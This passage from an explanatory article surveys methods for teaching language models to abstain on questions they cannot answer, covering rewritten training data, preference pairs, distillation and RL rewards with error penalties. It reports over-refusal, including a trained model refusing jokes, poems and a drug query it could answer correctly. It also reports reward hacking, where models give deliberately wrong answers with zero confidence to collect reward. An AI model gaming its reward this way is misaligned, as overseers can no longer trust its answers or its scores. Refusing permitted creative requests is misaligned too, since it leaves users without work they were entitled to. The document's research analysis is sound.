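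How well the recipes work depends on how much the model knows about the subject. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with R-Tuning-R answered under 6% of questions and got 22% of those right, no better than random guessing. A 13-billion-parameter model trained the same way answered 43% and got 57% of those right. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 70B was also better than smaller models at telling apart the questions it could and couldn't answer.

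### Rewriting longer answers

A trivia question usually tests one fact, but an ordinary response may contain dozens. A model may know only some of them, so a developer who accepts or rejects whole responses will either keep facts the model doesn't know or discard facts it does. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods for longer answers, using 3,468 requests and responses from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations. The responses made 18.5 separate claims on average.

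FLAME, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the human response with one that the base model writes after seeing a few similar examples. It keeps the human response for requests that need no outside facts, such as summaries. The method assumes that a model knows whatever it writes, but a base model also guesses, so FLAME trains it on its own guesses too.

Evidence Rewrite, one of two new methods from Becker and colleagues, tries to fit demonstrations to what a model knows. It splits the base model's response into claims, checks each against Wikipedia, and has a second model write a new response from the supported ones. This removes false guesses but keeps those that happen to be true.

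The other two methods start from the human response. UNIT_cut, from Wu and colleagues (2025), removes the claims to which the base model assigns a low probability in context. This takes little compute, but the probability also depends on how the writer phrased the claim. Recall Rewrite, the second new method, questions the base model about each claim and keeps only those the model can recall consistently.

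### One claim through Recall Rewrite

One human demonstration answers "what is dark matter" and includes the claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the known universe. GPT-5 mini, which runs every step except answering the questions, writes five differently worded questions about this claim. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, answers each question twice. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each of the ten answers implies the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated to it.

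Let e_j be the number of answers to question j that imply the claim, and d_j the number that contradict it. The claim counts as known if

#{j : e_j ≥ 1} ≥ 2 and #{j : d_j ≥ 1} ≤ 2

A claim counts as known only if at least two of the five questions produce an answer that implies it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it. For dark matter, all ten answers gave 27%, which is its share of the universe's total mass and energy, not of its matter. No question produced an answer that implied the claim and all five produced contradictions, so the claim counted as unknown. The rewritten target omits the sentence and keeps the rest of the definition. The claim is true, but Recall Rewrite removes it because this model doesn't reliably recall it.

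The procedure removes claims the model does not know, and if too little remains, it replaces the response with a refusal. One request quoted some lyrics and asked for the song, and the human response correctly named "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles. The base model named U2's "Beautiful Day" ten times out of ten, so the new target says there is insufficient information to answer. The procedure replaced 302 of the 3,467 responses it could process with refusals.

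The test makes mistakes when its questions test the wrong thing. Another response said that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. The new information was the year, which the model gave in nine of its ten answers, but every question also asked for the city. On three questions, the model gave the wrong city once. The rule allows only two contradicted questions, so the claim counted as unknown. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed because its questions mentioned Kraków.

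### Fewer false claims, and fewer claims

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on each version of the data and asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people. An automated pipeline split the biographies into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The factuality score is the average share of supported claims per response, and it counts a refusal as 100% supported.

| Training data | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Factuality score |
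|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original responses | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT_cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

The rise from 34.1 to 76.4 overstates how much the writing improved, because Recall Rewrite's model refused half the requests and each refusal scored 100. Excluding refusals, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. But for the 248 people whom both models described, that share was about 49% for the standard model and 56% for Recall Rewrite's. Most of the improvement therefore came from refusing to write about people the model knew little about.

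Refusing was usually the right decision. The standard model wrote about 248 of the 252 people that Recall Rewrite's model refused to describe, and for 224 of those 248, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. Based on the published averages, the refusals removed roughly 5,100 false claims and 1,400 true ones, and many of the true ones could apply to almost anyone.

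The refusals were less well chosen on WildHalu, a set of 500 varied subjects, about half without a Wikipedia page. The factuality score rose from 74.4 to 84.1, with 55 refusals. But for eight of the refused subjects, at least 70% of the standard model's claims were true. One was the blood thinner Lovenox, about which the standard model had made 21 claims, all correct.

To check that unknown claims were responsible, the researchers built three training sets from the same requests. Each had 1,777 ordinary responses and the same number of refusals, 302, and they varied only the share of known claims among the facts that a response kept. The biography results were:

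| Known claims in the targets | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, yet the first refused 214 times and the last only four. This is likely because a refusal is informative only if the other demonstrations stay within what the model knows. If the model is also trained to state unknown facts in its ordinary responses, its sense of what it knows no longer helps it predict when to refuse. Making half the claims unknown did almost as much harm as making all of them unknown. The test covers one model and one dataset, and the responses also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first set and 12.6 in the last.

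Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage over UNIT_cut seems to come from teaching the model to refuse rather than from testing each claim more accurately. In another run, the researchers kept Recall Rewrite's usual filter but included only 100 refusals in the training data. The model then refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and 43.9% of its claims were supported, slightly below UNIT_cut's 45.1%.

Some of those refusals trained the model to refuse when it shouldn't. In seven cases, the rewriting model refused even though the procedure had removed no claims. One was a simple logic puzzle about whether someone who had eaten no food could have eaten pizza. Other training examples gave a refusal as the response to requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!" The trained model then refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing.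 On the prompts it didn't refuse, it did about as well as the standard model.

### Preference pairs from the model's own answers

A developer can also train on comparisons between responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the same question x and minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

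π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, π_ref is the probability from a frozen earlier copy, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The method needs neither a reward model nor new samples during training, so it is simpler than full RL.

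Cheng and colleagues trained a model with Idk-SFT on half of their data, then sampled its answers to the other half to build preference pairs. For a known question, they marked a correct answer from the model as preferred and "I don't know" as rejected. For an unknown question, they marked "I don't know" as preferred and the model's wrong answer as rejected. Ordinary SFT only trains the model to produce a given answer, whereas training on these pairs also penalises the model's own wrong answers and needless abstention.

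DPO recovered many of the answers that Idk-SFT had suppressed. Correct answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3% of the trivia questions, while correct abstentions fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. The sum of the two was three points higher than after SFT alone, but on Natural Questions it was three points lower because the model answered too many questions it didn't know. DPO may therefore have changed how readily the model answers more than how well it judges its own knowledge.

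These pairs reflect the model's own knowledge, because its own results decide which response is preferred. That is less clear for an earlier method. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) also used DPO but built the pairs by ranking a model's responses by factual accuracy, estimated either from a reference text or from the model's confidence. Checking against a reference worked better. FactAlign (Huang and Chen, 2024) is a later preference-based method for long answers.

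The model could write either response in such a pair, so training never requires a fact that it couldn't produce. But scoring the responses against a reference text doesn't show whether the model recalled a fact or guessed it. If model B writes "Oasis" by luck in one response and names another band in the second, the pair teaches it to prefer "Oasis", much as an ordinary demonstration would. A score based on the model's confidence would avoid this problem, though it would favour confident mistakes. Neither score teaches the model to abstain unless it abstains or hedges in some of the samples.

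### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation also uses the student's own responses. The student writes an answer, a teacher model computes the probability of each next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The responses show the student's mistakes, but the teacher's probabilities determine the corrections. If the teacher can name the venue where Oasis first played and the student can't, the teacher will still give the name a higher probability than "I don't know".

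How much this matters depends on how training measures disagreement. The averaging formula applies when the loss penalises the student for giving too little probability to what the teacher would write. A common form of on-policy distillation instead penalises the student for writing what the teacher considers improbable. An ideal student that can't tell which h is true then learns a geometric average of the teacher's probabilities:

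p(a) ∝ Π_h t_h(a)^P(h)

Here t_h(a) is the probability that the teacher gives to response a when h is the truth. Suppose the teacher gives the right band 97.7%, each of three wrong bands 0.1%, and "I don't know" 2%. With the first kind of loss, model B would say "I don't know" 2% of the time, like the teacher. With the second kind, it would say it about 44% of the time, because the teacher gives each wrong band a much lower probability than "I don't know". With that same loss, model A, which is nearly sure of Oasis, would say "I don't know" only about 4% of the time.

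In this idealised case, the student's own uncertainty does affect what it learns. But how often it learns to abstain depends on small probabilities that nobody set for that purpose. If the teacher gave "I don't know" a probability of 0.1% instead of 2%, B would abstain less than 4% of the time. Kim and colleagues' mathematics experiments are another reason for caution, since an informed teacher harmed the student even when it corrected the student's own attempts. A teacher with no extra knowledge, such as the frozen copy that Kaplan and colleagues used, avoids the mismatch but can pass on only the abstention behaviour it already has.

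### How long do the labels last?

Every label describes the model at the time of the test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that testing in advance takes a lot of resources and ties the labels to one checkpoint, a saved version of the model. Fine-tuning changes what that model can recall, so some labels may be wrong before training ends. The DPO pairs above solve only part of this problem, because the responses came from the partly trained model but the labels for known and unknown questions came from the original one.

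A new base model needs new labels. For Recall Rewrite, the calls to GPT-5 mini cost about $44 for the whole dataset, and the base model had to produce nearly 400,000 answers. About two thirds of the $44 went on splitting responses into claims and writing questions. A developer could reuse those claims and questions for another model, but would have to redo the answers, judgements and rewriting. This is affordable for 3,468 examples, but Becker and colleagues expect large instruction datasets to need a cheaper test.

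A yes-or-no label also discards information about q(x). Someone asking about a drug dose may want the model to abstain unless it is nearly certain, while someone doing a pub quiz may welcome a guess. Yang and colleagues kept more of this information in another version of their recipe by starting each target with a phrase such as "I'm about 90% confident". Cheng and colleagues combined the labels from all ten possible thresholds and put a confidence level in each prompt, so a user could make the model more or less cautious without retraining it.

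A developer could keep the labels current by testing the model again after each round of training and rewriting the targets to match the results. The more often the developer does this, the closer the procedure comes to on-policy RL.

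## Why can rewards on a model's own answers teach it when to abstain?

In on-policy RL, a grader scores the model's own answers, so nobody has to sort the questions into known and unknown beforehand. If the penalty for a wrong answer is large enough, answering brings more reward than abstaining on known questions, and less on unknown ones.

### The break-even point

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, where the developer chooses the penalty λ. A model that answers question x is right with probability q(x) and wrong otherwise, so on average it earns

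q(x) − λ(1 − q(x)) = (1 + λ)q(x) − λ

An abstention always earns 0, so answering pays only if

q(x) > λ / (1 + λ)

The table applies this to the Boardwalk question for two models. Model A names Oasis nine times in ten, and a new model, C, names it three times in ten.

| Penalty λ | Answering pays if q(x) is above | Model A (q = 0.9) earns by answering | Model C (q = 0.3) earns by answering |
|---|---|---|---|
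| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 | −1.8 |

With no penalty, both models should answer. With a penalty of 1 or 3, A should still answer and C should abstain. The grader needs only the correct answer, Oasis. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 appear nowhere in the training data, but they determine each model's average reward.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule and adds that a model following it perfectly with λ = 3 would answer only questions on which q(x) was above 0.75, so more than 75% of its answers would be right. The paper presents this as ideal behaviour and not a guarantee, since training may not find the best policy.

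Only the gaps between the three rewards matter. For any set of rewards in which a correct answer earns the most, answering pays if

q(x) > (abstention − wrong) / (correct − wrong)

In Kang and colleagues' experiment, rewards of +2, 0 and −3 give a cut-off of 3/5, or 0.6. A developer can instead give partial credit for abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that giving 75% credit for a blank, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3.

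### One question, two kinds of update

To see how the reward changes a model, suppose A and C can each give only three responses to the Boardwalk question: "Oasis", the name of one other band, and "I don't know". Both currently abstain half the time. Each model produces 20 responses, and the penalty is 1.

Of Model A's 20 responses, ten are "I don't know", nine are "Oasis" and one is the wrong band. The rewards add up to 8, an average of 0.4 per response. A simple policy-gradient method subtracts this average from each response's reward to get its advantage, which is 0.6 for "Oasis", −0.4 for "I don't know" and −1.4 for the wrong band. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

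Model C says "I don't know" ten times, "Oasis" three times and the wrong band seven times. Its average reward is −0.2, so an abstention, which earns 0, now has an advantage of 0.2. The advantage is 1.2 for "Oasis" and −0.8 for the wrong band.

The update changes the internal scores that a language model turns into probabilities. In this simplified case, each response's score changes in proportion to its advantage times its share of the 20 samples. SFT on the target "Oasis" instead raises the target's score by 1 minus its current probability, and lowers each other response's score by its own current probability.

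| Response | RL: model A | RL: model C | SFT on "Oasis": model A | SFT on "Oasis": model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oasis" | +0.27 | +0.18 | +0.55 | +0.85 |
| The other band | −0.07 | −0.28 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| "I don't know" | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

SFT lowers the score for "I don't know" by the same amount in both models. It even pushes C harder towards "Oasis", because C was less likely to give that answer. An SFT target of "I don't know" would have the opposite fault, raising the score for that response by 0.50 in both models.

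RL makes "I don't know" less likely for A and more likely for C. If we add these changes to the scores in full, a much larger step than developers would take, A's abstention rate falls from 50% to 39% and C's rises to 55%. With other penalties too, "I don't know" becomes more likely whenever q(x) is below the break-even point, because the average reward is then negative.

RL also makes C more likely to say "Oasis", because the grader rewards a lucky guess the same as a recalled fact. Goldberg accepts that a model may at first learn to make things up, but he argues that made-up answers are mostly wrong, so their bad scores will eventually outweigh the lucky ones. This is true if a wrong answer scores less than an abstention, as it does in the reward he suggests, which is very high for a correct answer, medium-low for abstaining and strongly negative for an error.

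The next batch of samples comes from the updated model, so the training signal changes with what the model knows. If C learned the fact well enough to name Oasis six times in ten, answering would earn 0.2 on average and "I don't know" would start to become less likely. An example labeled "unknown" before training would still train C to abstain.

People can still contribute what they know. Goldberg proposes using the human-written responses as an answer key. A second model would check whether the trained model's response has the same meaning. The demonstration that taught B to guess would then only supply the correct answer, "Oasis".

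Goldberg gives another reason, from learning theory, to score a model's own attempts. Someone who controls all the demonstrations can mislead a learner by leaving out important examples, even by accident. A learner is harder to mislead if it can try its own ideas and find out which are wrong. Scoring Model B's own samples lets the grader penalize the wrong bands the model gives most often, which would never appear in a set of correct demonstrations.

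However, the update can only strengthen responses the model produces. If C never produced "I don't know", its 20 samples would contain no abstention to reward. Goldberg therefore suggests first doing some supervised training on "I don't know", as Kang and colleagues did.

### When guessing is the best policy

RL with no penalty for wrong answers makes the problem worse. Any answer with some chance of being right then earns more on average than abstaining, so the best policy is always to guess. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most language models are in roughly this situation. They compare it to an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a blank or a wrong answer. A student who always guesses will on average outscore an equally knowledgeable student who leaves blanks.

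They prove the point for any grader that awards only 1 or 0 and always gives an abstention 0. At least one possible answer must have some chance of being correct, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, however uncertain the model is.

Most of their argument concerns benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They examined ten influential ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which scores responses to real user requests from 1 to 10. But its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair response that contains hallucinations. They think adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests still reward guessing.

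Two OpenAI models show how misleading accuracy can be. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues measured the following:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 per 100 questions and o4-mini −56.2, both below the zero they would get by declining every question.

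The same team tested whether relying on accuracy alone would lead a developer to reject a remedy. They had GPT-5 and three other leading models, all since superseded, answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. But with a penalty of 1 per error, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Accuracy also fell for the other three models, while their penalised scores rose.

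This is good evidence that the usual tests favour guessing, but less direct evidence about training. A benchmark changes a model only through the developer, who may choose training data, methods and final versions partly by benchmark scores, but could still penalise errors during RL. Kang and colleagues' experiment tested training directly, and their models increasingly guessed when an abstention scored as badly as an error.

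### What happens to calibration

Pre-training has a built-in pressure towards calibration. If a model gave the texts it considers likely too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, and training would tend to find that improvement. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why base models are often well calibrated and why they hallucinate. Their main theorem, in its simplest form, is

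err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a falsehood, and err_class is the error rate when the model's own probabilities are used to sort statements into true and false, on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ is a measure of miscalibration.

A birthday has 364 false dates for each true one, so |V|/|E| is small. If the model has no information about the birthday, it can't separate the true date from the false ones, so err_class is close to one half. By the theorem, a calibrated model will then nearly always generate a false date, and a model can avoid this only if δ is large.

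A model that learns to abstain may therefore have to lose calibration in this technical sense, meaning that its probabilities would match the text it learned from less closely. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, says in a talk that post-training reduced both hallucination and calibration in GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues also reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a program that answers from a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

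GPT-4's published curves show another kind of calibration loss, because they come from multiple-choice questions on which the model had to pick a letter. Rewarding only correct answers could cause this. Suppose a calibrated base model gives A a 60% chance of being right and chooses it 60% of the time. It gets the most reward by choosing A every time, so RL pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. The model may still have information about its uncertainty, but the letter probabilities no longer show it. GPT-4's training also involved human preferences, so this may be only part of the explanation.

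In a newer study, *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small open-weight models to state their confidence with each answer. When the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the stated confidence, the models generally ended up more overconfident than with rewards that took confidence into account. But Tan and colleagues also cite work that found overconfidence in pre-trained models, so their comparison is better evidence that rewarding correctness alone fails to fix overconfidence than that it causes it.

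Leading models also misjudge when to answer. Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how their answers to SimpleQA questions would be scored. With penalties equivalent to 3 or 9 points per error, all four scored below zero on average, so each would have done better by always abstaining. The models abstained more when the penalty was higher, but not enough. Because the test didn't include their base versions, it can't show whether post-training made their judgement worse.

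### Did InstructGPT show the opposite?

A reader of Goldberg's essay objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT hallucinated more after RL than after SFT alone. The results table that OpenAI published with its announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), shows this increase. With all model sizes combined, the hallucination rate was 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after SFT and 17.2% for InstructGPT.

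However, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind the post, the figure counted made-up information in closed-domain tasks such as summarisation, where the response should use only the supplied text. It did not measure ignorance of facts. Goldberg calls such requests text-grounded, and his argument gives no reason to expect SFT to teach guessing on them.

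InstructGPT's reward also differed from the one analysed here. People ranked the models' responses, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and RL trained InstructGPT to score well with that reward model. OpenAI told the people ranking responses for the training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness, and reversed that priority only for the final evaluation. A helpful-looking response with an invented detail could therefore have received a higher reward than a plainer, accurate one.

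Another reader replied that the figure didn't show differences between model sizes, and that the SFT model hallucinated less than InstructGPT only at the largest size. If so, the objection would apply only to that size, but this wouldn't explain why RL did worse there.

TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, is closer to the requests at issue because the model receives no source text. The table gives automatic scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. The first figure is the share of responses that were true, including non-committal ones. The figure in brackets is the share that were both true and informative. InstructGPT is the version trained with some pre-training text mixed into RL.

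| Prompt | SFT | RL | RL with pre-training text (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example questions and answers | 51.5% (27.1%) | 75.5% (75.2%) | 71.2% (68.9%) |
| Instruction to say "I have no comment" unless certain | 66.5% (25.7%) | 87.9% (38.2%) | 81.5% (49.4%) |
| Both | 85.2% (20.6%) | 94.4% (58.8%) | 61.0% (31.5%) |

With every prompt, both RL versions gave more responses that were both true and informative than SFT did. The only reversal was that InstructGPT gave a smaller share of true responses than SFT when the prompt contained both the examples and the instruction. These results considerably weaken the objection, but they don't confirm Goldberg's argument, because preference training could teach a model to reject popular myths without making it better at recognising which obscure facts it doesn't know.

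### Rewards for stated confidence

A penalty for errors trains a model to apply one cut-off. A developer can instead ask for an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and reward the model for making c match q(x). One way to do this is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Written as a reward, it gives −(1 − c)² when the answer is right and −c² when it is wrong. With q short for q(x), the average reward is

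E(c) = −q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c²

Differentiating with respect to c gives

dE/dc = 2q(1 − c) − 2(1 − q)c = 2(q − c)

The derivative is zero only at c = q, and the second derivative is −2, so the average reward is highest there. Model C, with a q of 0.3, earns −0.21 on average if it states 30% and −0.57 if it states 90%. An error of c − q in the stated confidence lowers the average reward by (c − q)². A reward that is highest on average when the forecaster reports its true probability is called a proper scoring rule.

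The logarithmic score is also proper. It gives ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the model's confidence c approaches 1. Rewarding Doubt, a method from Bani-Harouni and colleagues (2026), uses a version of this score that clips extreme values. Tan and colleagues group it with methods that train calibration and treat accuracy as secondary.

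If the same training also shapes the answers, a proper scoring rule can make the model worse at answering. When the stated confidence equals q, the Brier reward averages −q(1 − q), which is −0.21 for model C. C could instead earn exactly 0 every time by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as a film title, and stating a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

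Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, avoids this by adding 1 for a correct answer. The average reward with an honest confidence becomes q − q(1 − q) = q², which rises with q, so the model does best by answering as well as it can and reporting its confidence accurately. But if the developer doubles the calibration term, the average becomes q(2q − 1), which is negative for any q between 0 and 0.5. The model then gets a higher average reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer to any question it is more likely than not to get wrong.

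Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct with different rewards. For one dataset, they removed two of the source texts that come with each HotpotQA question, so the model sometimes had to rely on what it already knew. The other dataset shown here, DeepMath, contains mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
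|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness plus Brier score (RLCR's reward) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness plus double Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

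RLCR's reward kept accuracy close to that of ordinary RL. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, it also produced well-calibrated confidence, while the model trained with ordinary RL was the most overconfident of those plotted. Consistent with the theory, the rewards it implies are hackable did the most harm, in relative terms, on hard questions. But on HotpotQA with all sources included, both combinations of a hackable reward with a correctness reward lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. A smaller logarithmic term also preserved accuracy.

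A reward that is sound in theory may not work as well in practice. Tan and colleagues designed one that combines features of the Brier and logarithmic scores, and proved that it resists hacking. The model trained with it reached only 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems.

Some of this "hacking" resembles abstention. The researchers found responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which their grader counted as wrong. Under the double Brier score, a model that responds this way whenever q is below 0.5 follows the same policy that a penalty of 1 encourages. A developer may want this on a question about an obscure fact, but on DeepMath it meant that the model gave up on problems it could have learned to solve.

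The two kinds of reward have a closer mathematical connection. Imagine that the model faces the same question at every possible cut-off t from 0 to 1, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) at each. Stating a confidence of c amounts to answering wherever t is below c and abstaining wherever it is above. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up the rewards across cut-offs, with any positive weights for which the total is finite, gives a reward that encourages both accuracy and honest confidence. For a correct answer the total is

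f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

and for a wrong one it is

g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) t/(1 − t) dt

where w(t) is the weight on cut-off t. If w(t) = 2(1 − t), these work out as 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which is RLCR's reward. Training a model to state its confidence can therefore amount to training it to abstain at many cut-offs at once. But a stated confidence still needs someone to decide what to do with it, whereas a model trained to abstain makes that decision itself, at a fixed cut-off or at one that the user sets in the prompt.

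### What the derivation assumes

These results assume the grader is right. If a grader accepted 30% of model C's wrong answers, C would appear to be right 51% of the time, so with a penalty of 1 it would learn to answer.

They also assume that the model can act on q(x), which requires an internal signal that tracks it. Suppose a model's q(x) is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the rest, but nothing inside the model distinguishes the two groups. With a penalty of 3, answering everything earns −1 per question on average, so the best it can learn is to abstain every time, even on questions it would usually get right. An imitator without a signal has a similar problem and would copy an average rate of abstention. Kadavath and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues found evidence of usable signals, but these partly reflect how difficult the question is or whether the name is familiar.

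Finally, the reward acts only on the training questions, but the developer wants the model to abstain appropriately on others. Repeating the same questions could undermine this. Each lucky guess makes the correct answer more likely, so after enough repetitions C would know that Oasis played at the Boardwalk, and answering would earn more reward than abstaining. If this happened across the whole training set, the rewards would no longer favor abstaining, although the model would know no more than before about questions it hadn't seen. Using new questions would reduce this risk. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, what the models learned carried over to new questions, but these were the same kinds of multiple-choice and trivia questions as in training.

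## What does a reward function need in order to reflect one model's knowledge?

In theory, when errors are penalized, a model gets the most reward by answering the questions it knows and abstaining on the rest. This assumes that the grader is right, that the model already abstains some of the time, and that the training algorithm uses the rewards as the developer wrote them. When one of these assumptions fails, training often produces a model that almost never abstains or almost always does.

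### Recognising a right answer

The grader for a short factual question normally has a reference answer, and comparing the response with it by fixed rules takes the least computation. If the reference is "Oasis", a strict comparison rejects "It was Oasis". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based graders recognised, on average, only 86% of correct responses to mathematics problems. They did worst on answers in unusual formats. *TinyV* (2025) traces such mistakes mainly to ordinary language in the response or the reference answer.

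Suppose a grader accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones. If the reward distinguishes only right from wrong, these errors weaken the training signal by a factor of 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Abstention makes the errors more serious, because "I don't know" earns the same reward however bad the grader is. A model that is right with probability q(x) appears to be right with probability ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)q(x). If the developer intended a cut-off of t, answering therefore pays only if

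q(x) > (t − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

If a grader accepts no wrong answers but rejects 14% of right ones, the model needs a higher chance of being right before answering is worth more than abstaining. A cut-off of 0.5 rises to 0.58, and one of 0.75 rises to 0.87. A cut-off of 0.9 rises to 1.05, which is above any possible probability, so the model gets the most reward by never answering, even on questions it always gets right.

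Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *TruthRL*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions with retrieved documents, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. With a language model as the grader, the trained model got 56.6% of test questions right and 19.4% wrong. With a rule-based grader, it declined nearly every question, getting 3.6% wrong and, by subtraction from the published scores, essentially none right. By the formula above, when the penalty is 1, rejecting more than half of all right answers is enough to cause this.

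Language models are better graders. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, using them raised the share of correct responses recognised on one dataset from 84% to 92%. However, the model in training could fool graders more easily if they had been fine-tuned for the job.

### What rankings leave out

Where a request has no reference answer, developers often use a reward model that has learned from people's choices between two responses. It gives each response a score r, and the scores predict how often raters will prefer response a to response b:

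P(a preferred to b) = e^(r_a) / (e^(r_a) + e^(r_b))

According to The Decoder, Schulman said in his 2023 talk that a reward model of this kind predicts which response is better but doesn't effectively signal how much better. The cut-off for answering depends on that difference. Suppose raters rank the right band first, "I don't know" second and a wrong band last. Rewards of 1, 0 and −0.1 fit that ranking and give a cut-off of 0.09. Rewards of 1, 0 and −9 also fit it, but give a cut-off of 0.9.

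The gaps between the scores reflect how often raters agree, not how much harm an error does. If nine in ten raters prefer the right answer to "I don't know", and nine in ten prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer, both gaps are ln 9, or about 2.2. The cut-off is then 0.5, whether the question comes from a pub quiz or concerns a drug dose. Schulman also pointed out that raters may lack the information to check a claim. Raters who can't tell that an answer is wrong may prefer it to "I don't know". If they do, the cut-off falls below zero, and guessing always has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

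Raters and reward models also tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatically certain ones 0.82, and hedged statements scored lowest. The human raters who supplied data for such models did not favour emphatic certainty, but they did mark down hedging. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical responses. Reward models consistently scored the more confident version higher, even when raters had rejected the response.

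### A model has to try abstaining

RL can't reward a model for abstaining if the model never says "I don't know". Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* with two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B. They gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining between runs. The questions came from medical entrance exams, with four options plus "I don't know". The table adds the cut-off that each reward implies.

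| Reward for abstaining | Cut-off | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 55.7% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10.3% / 41% |

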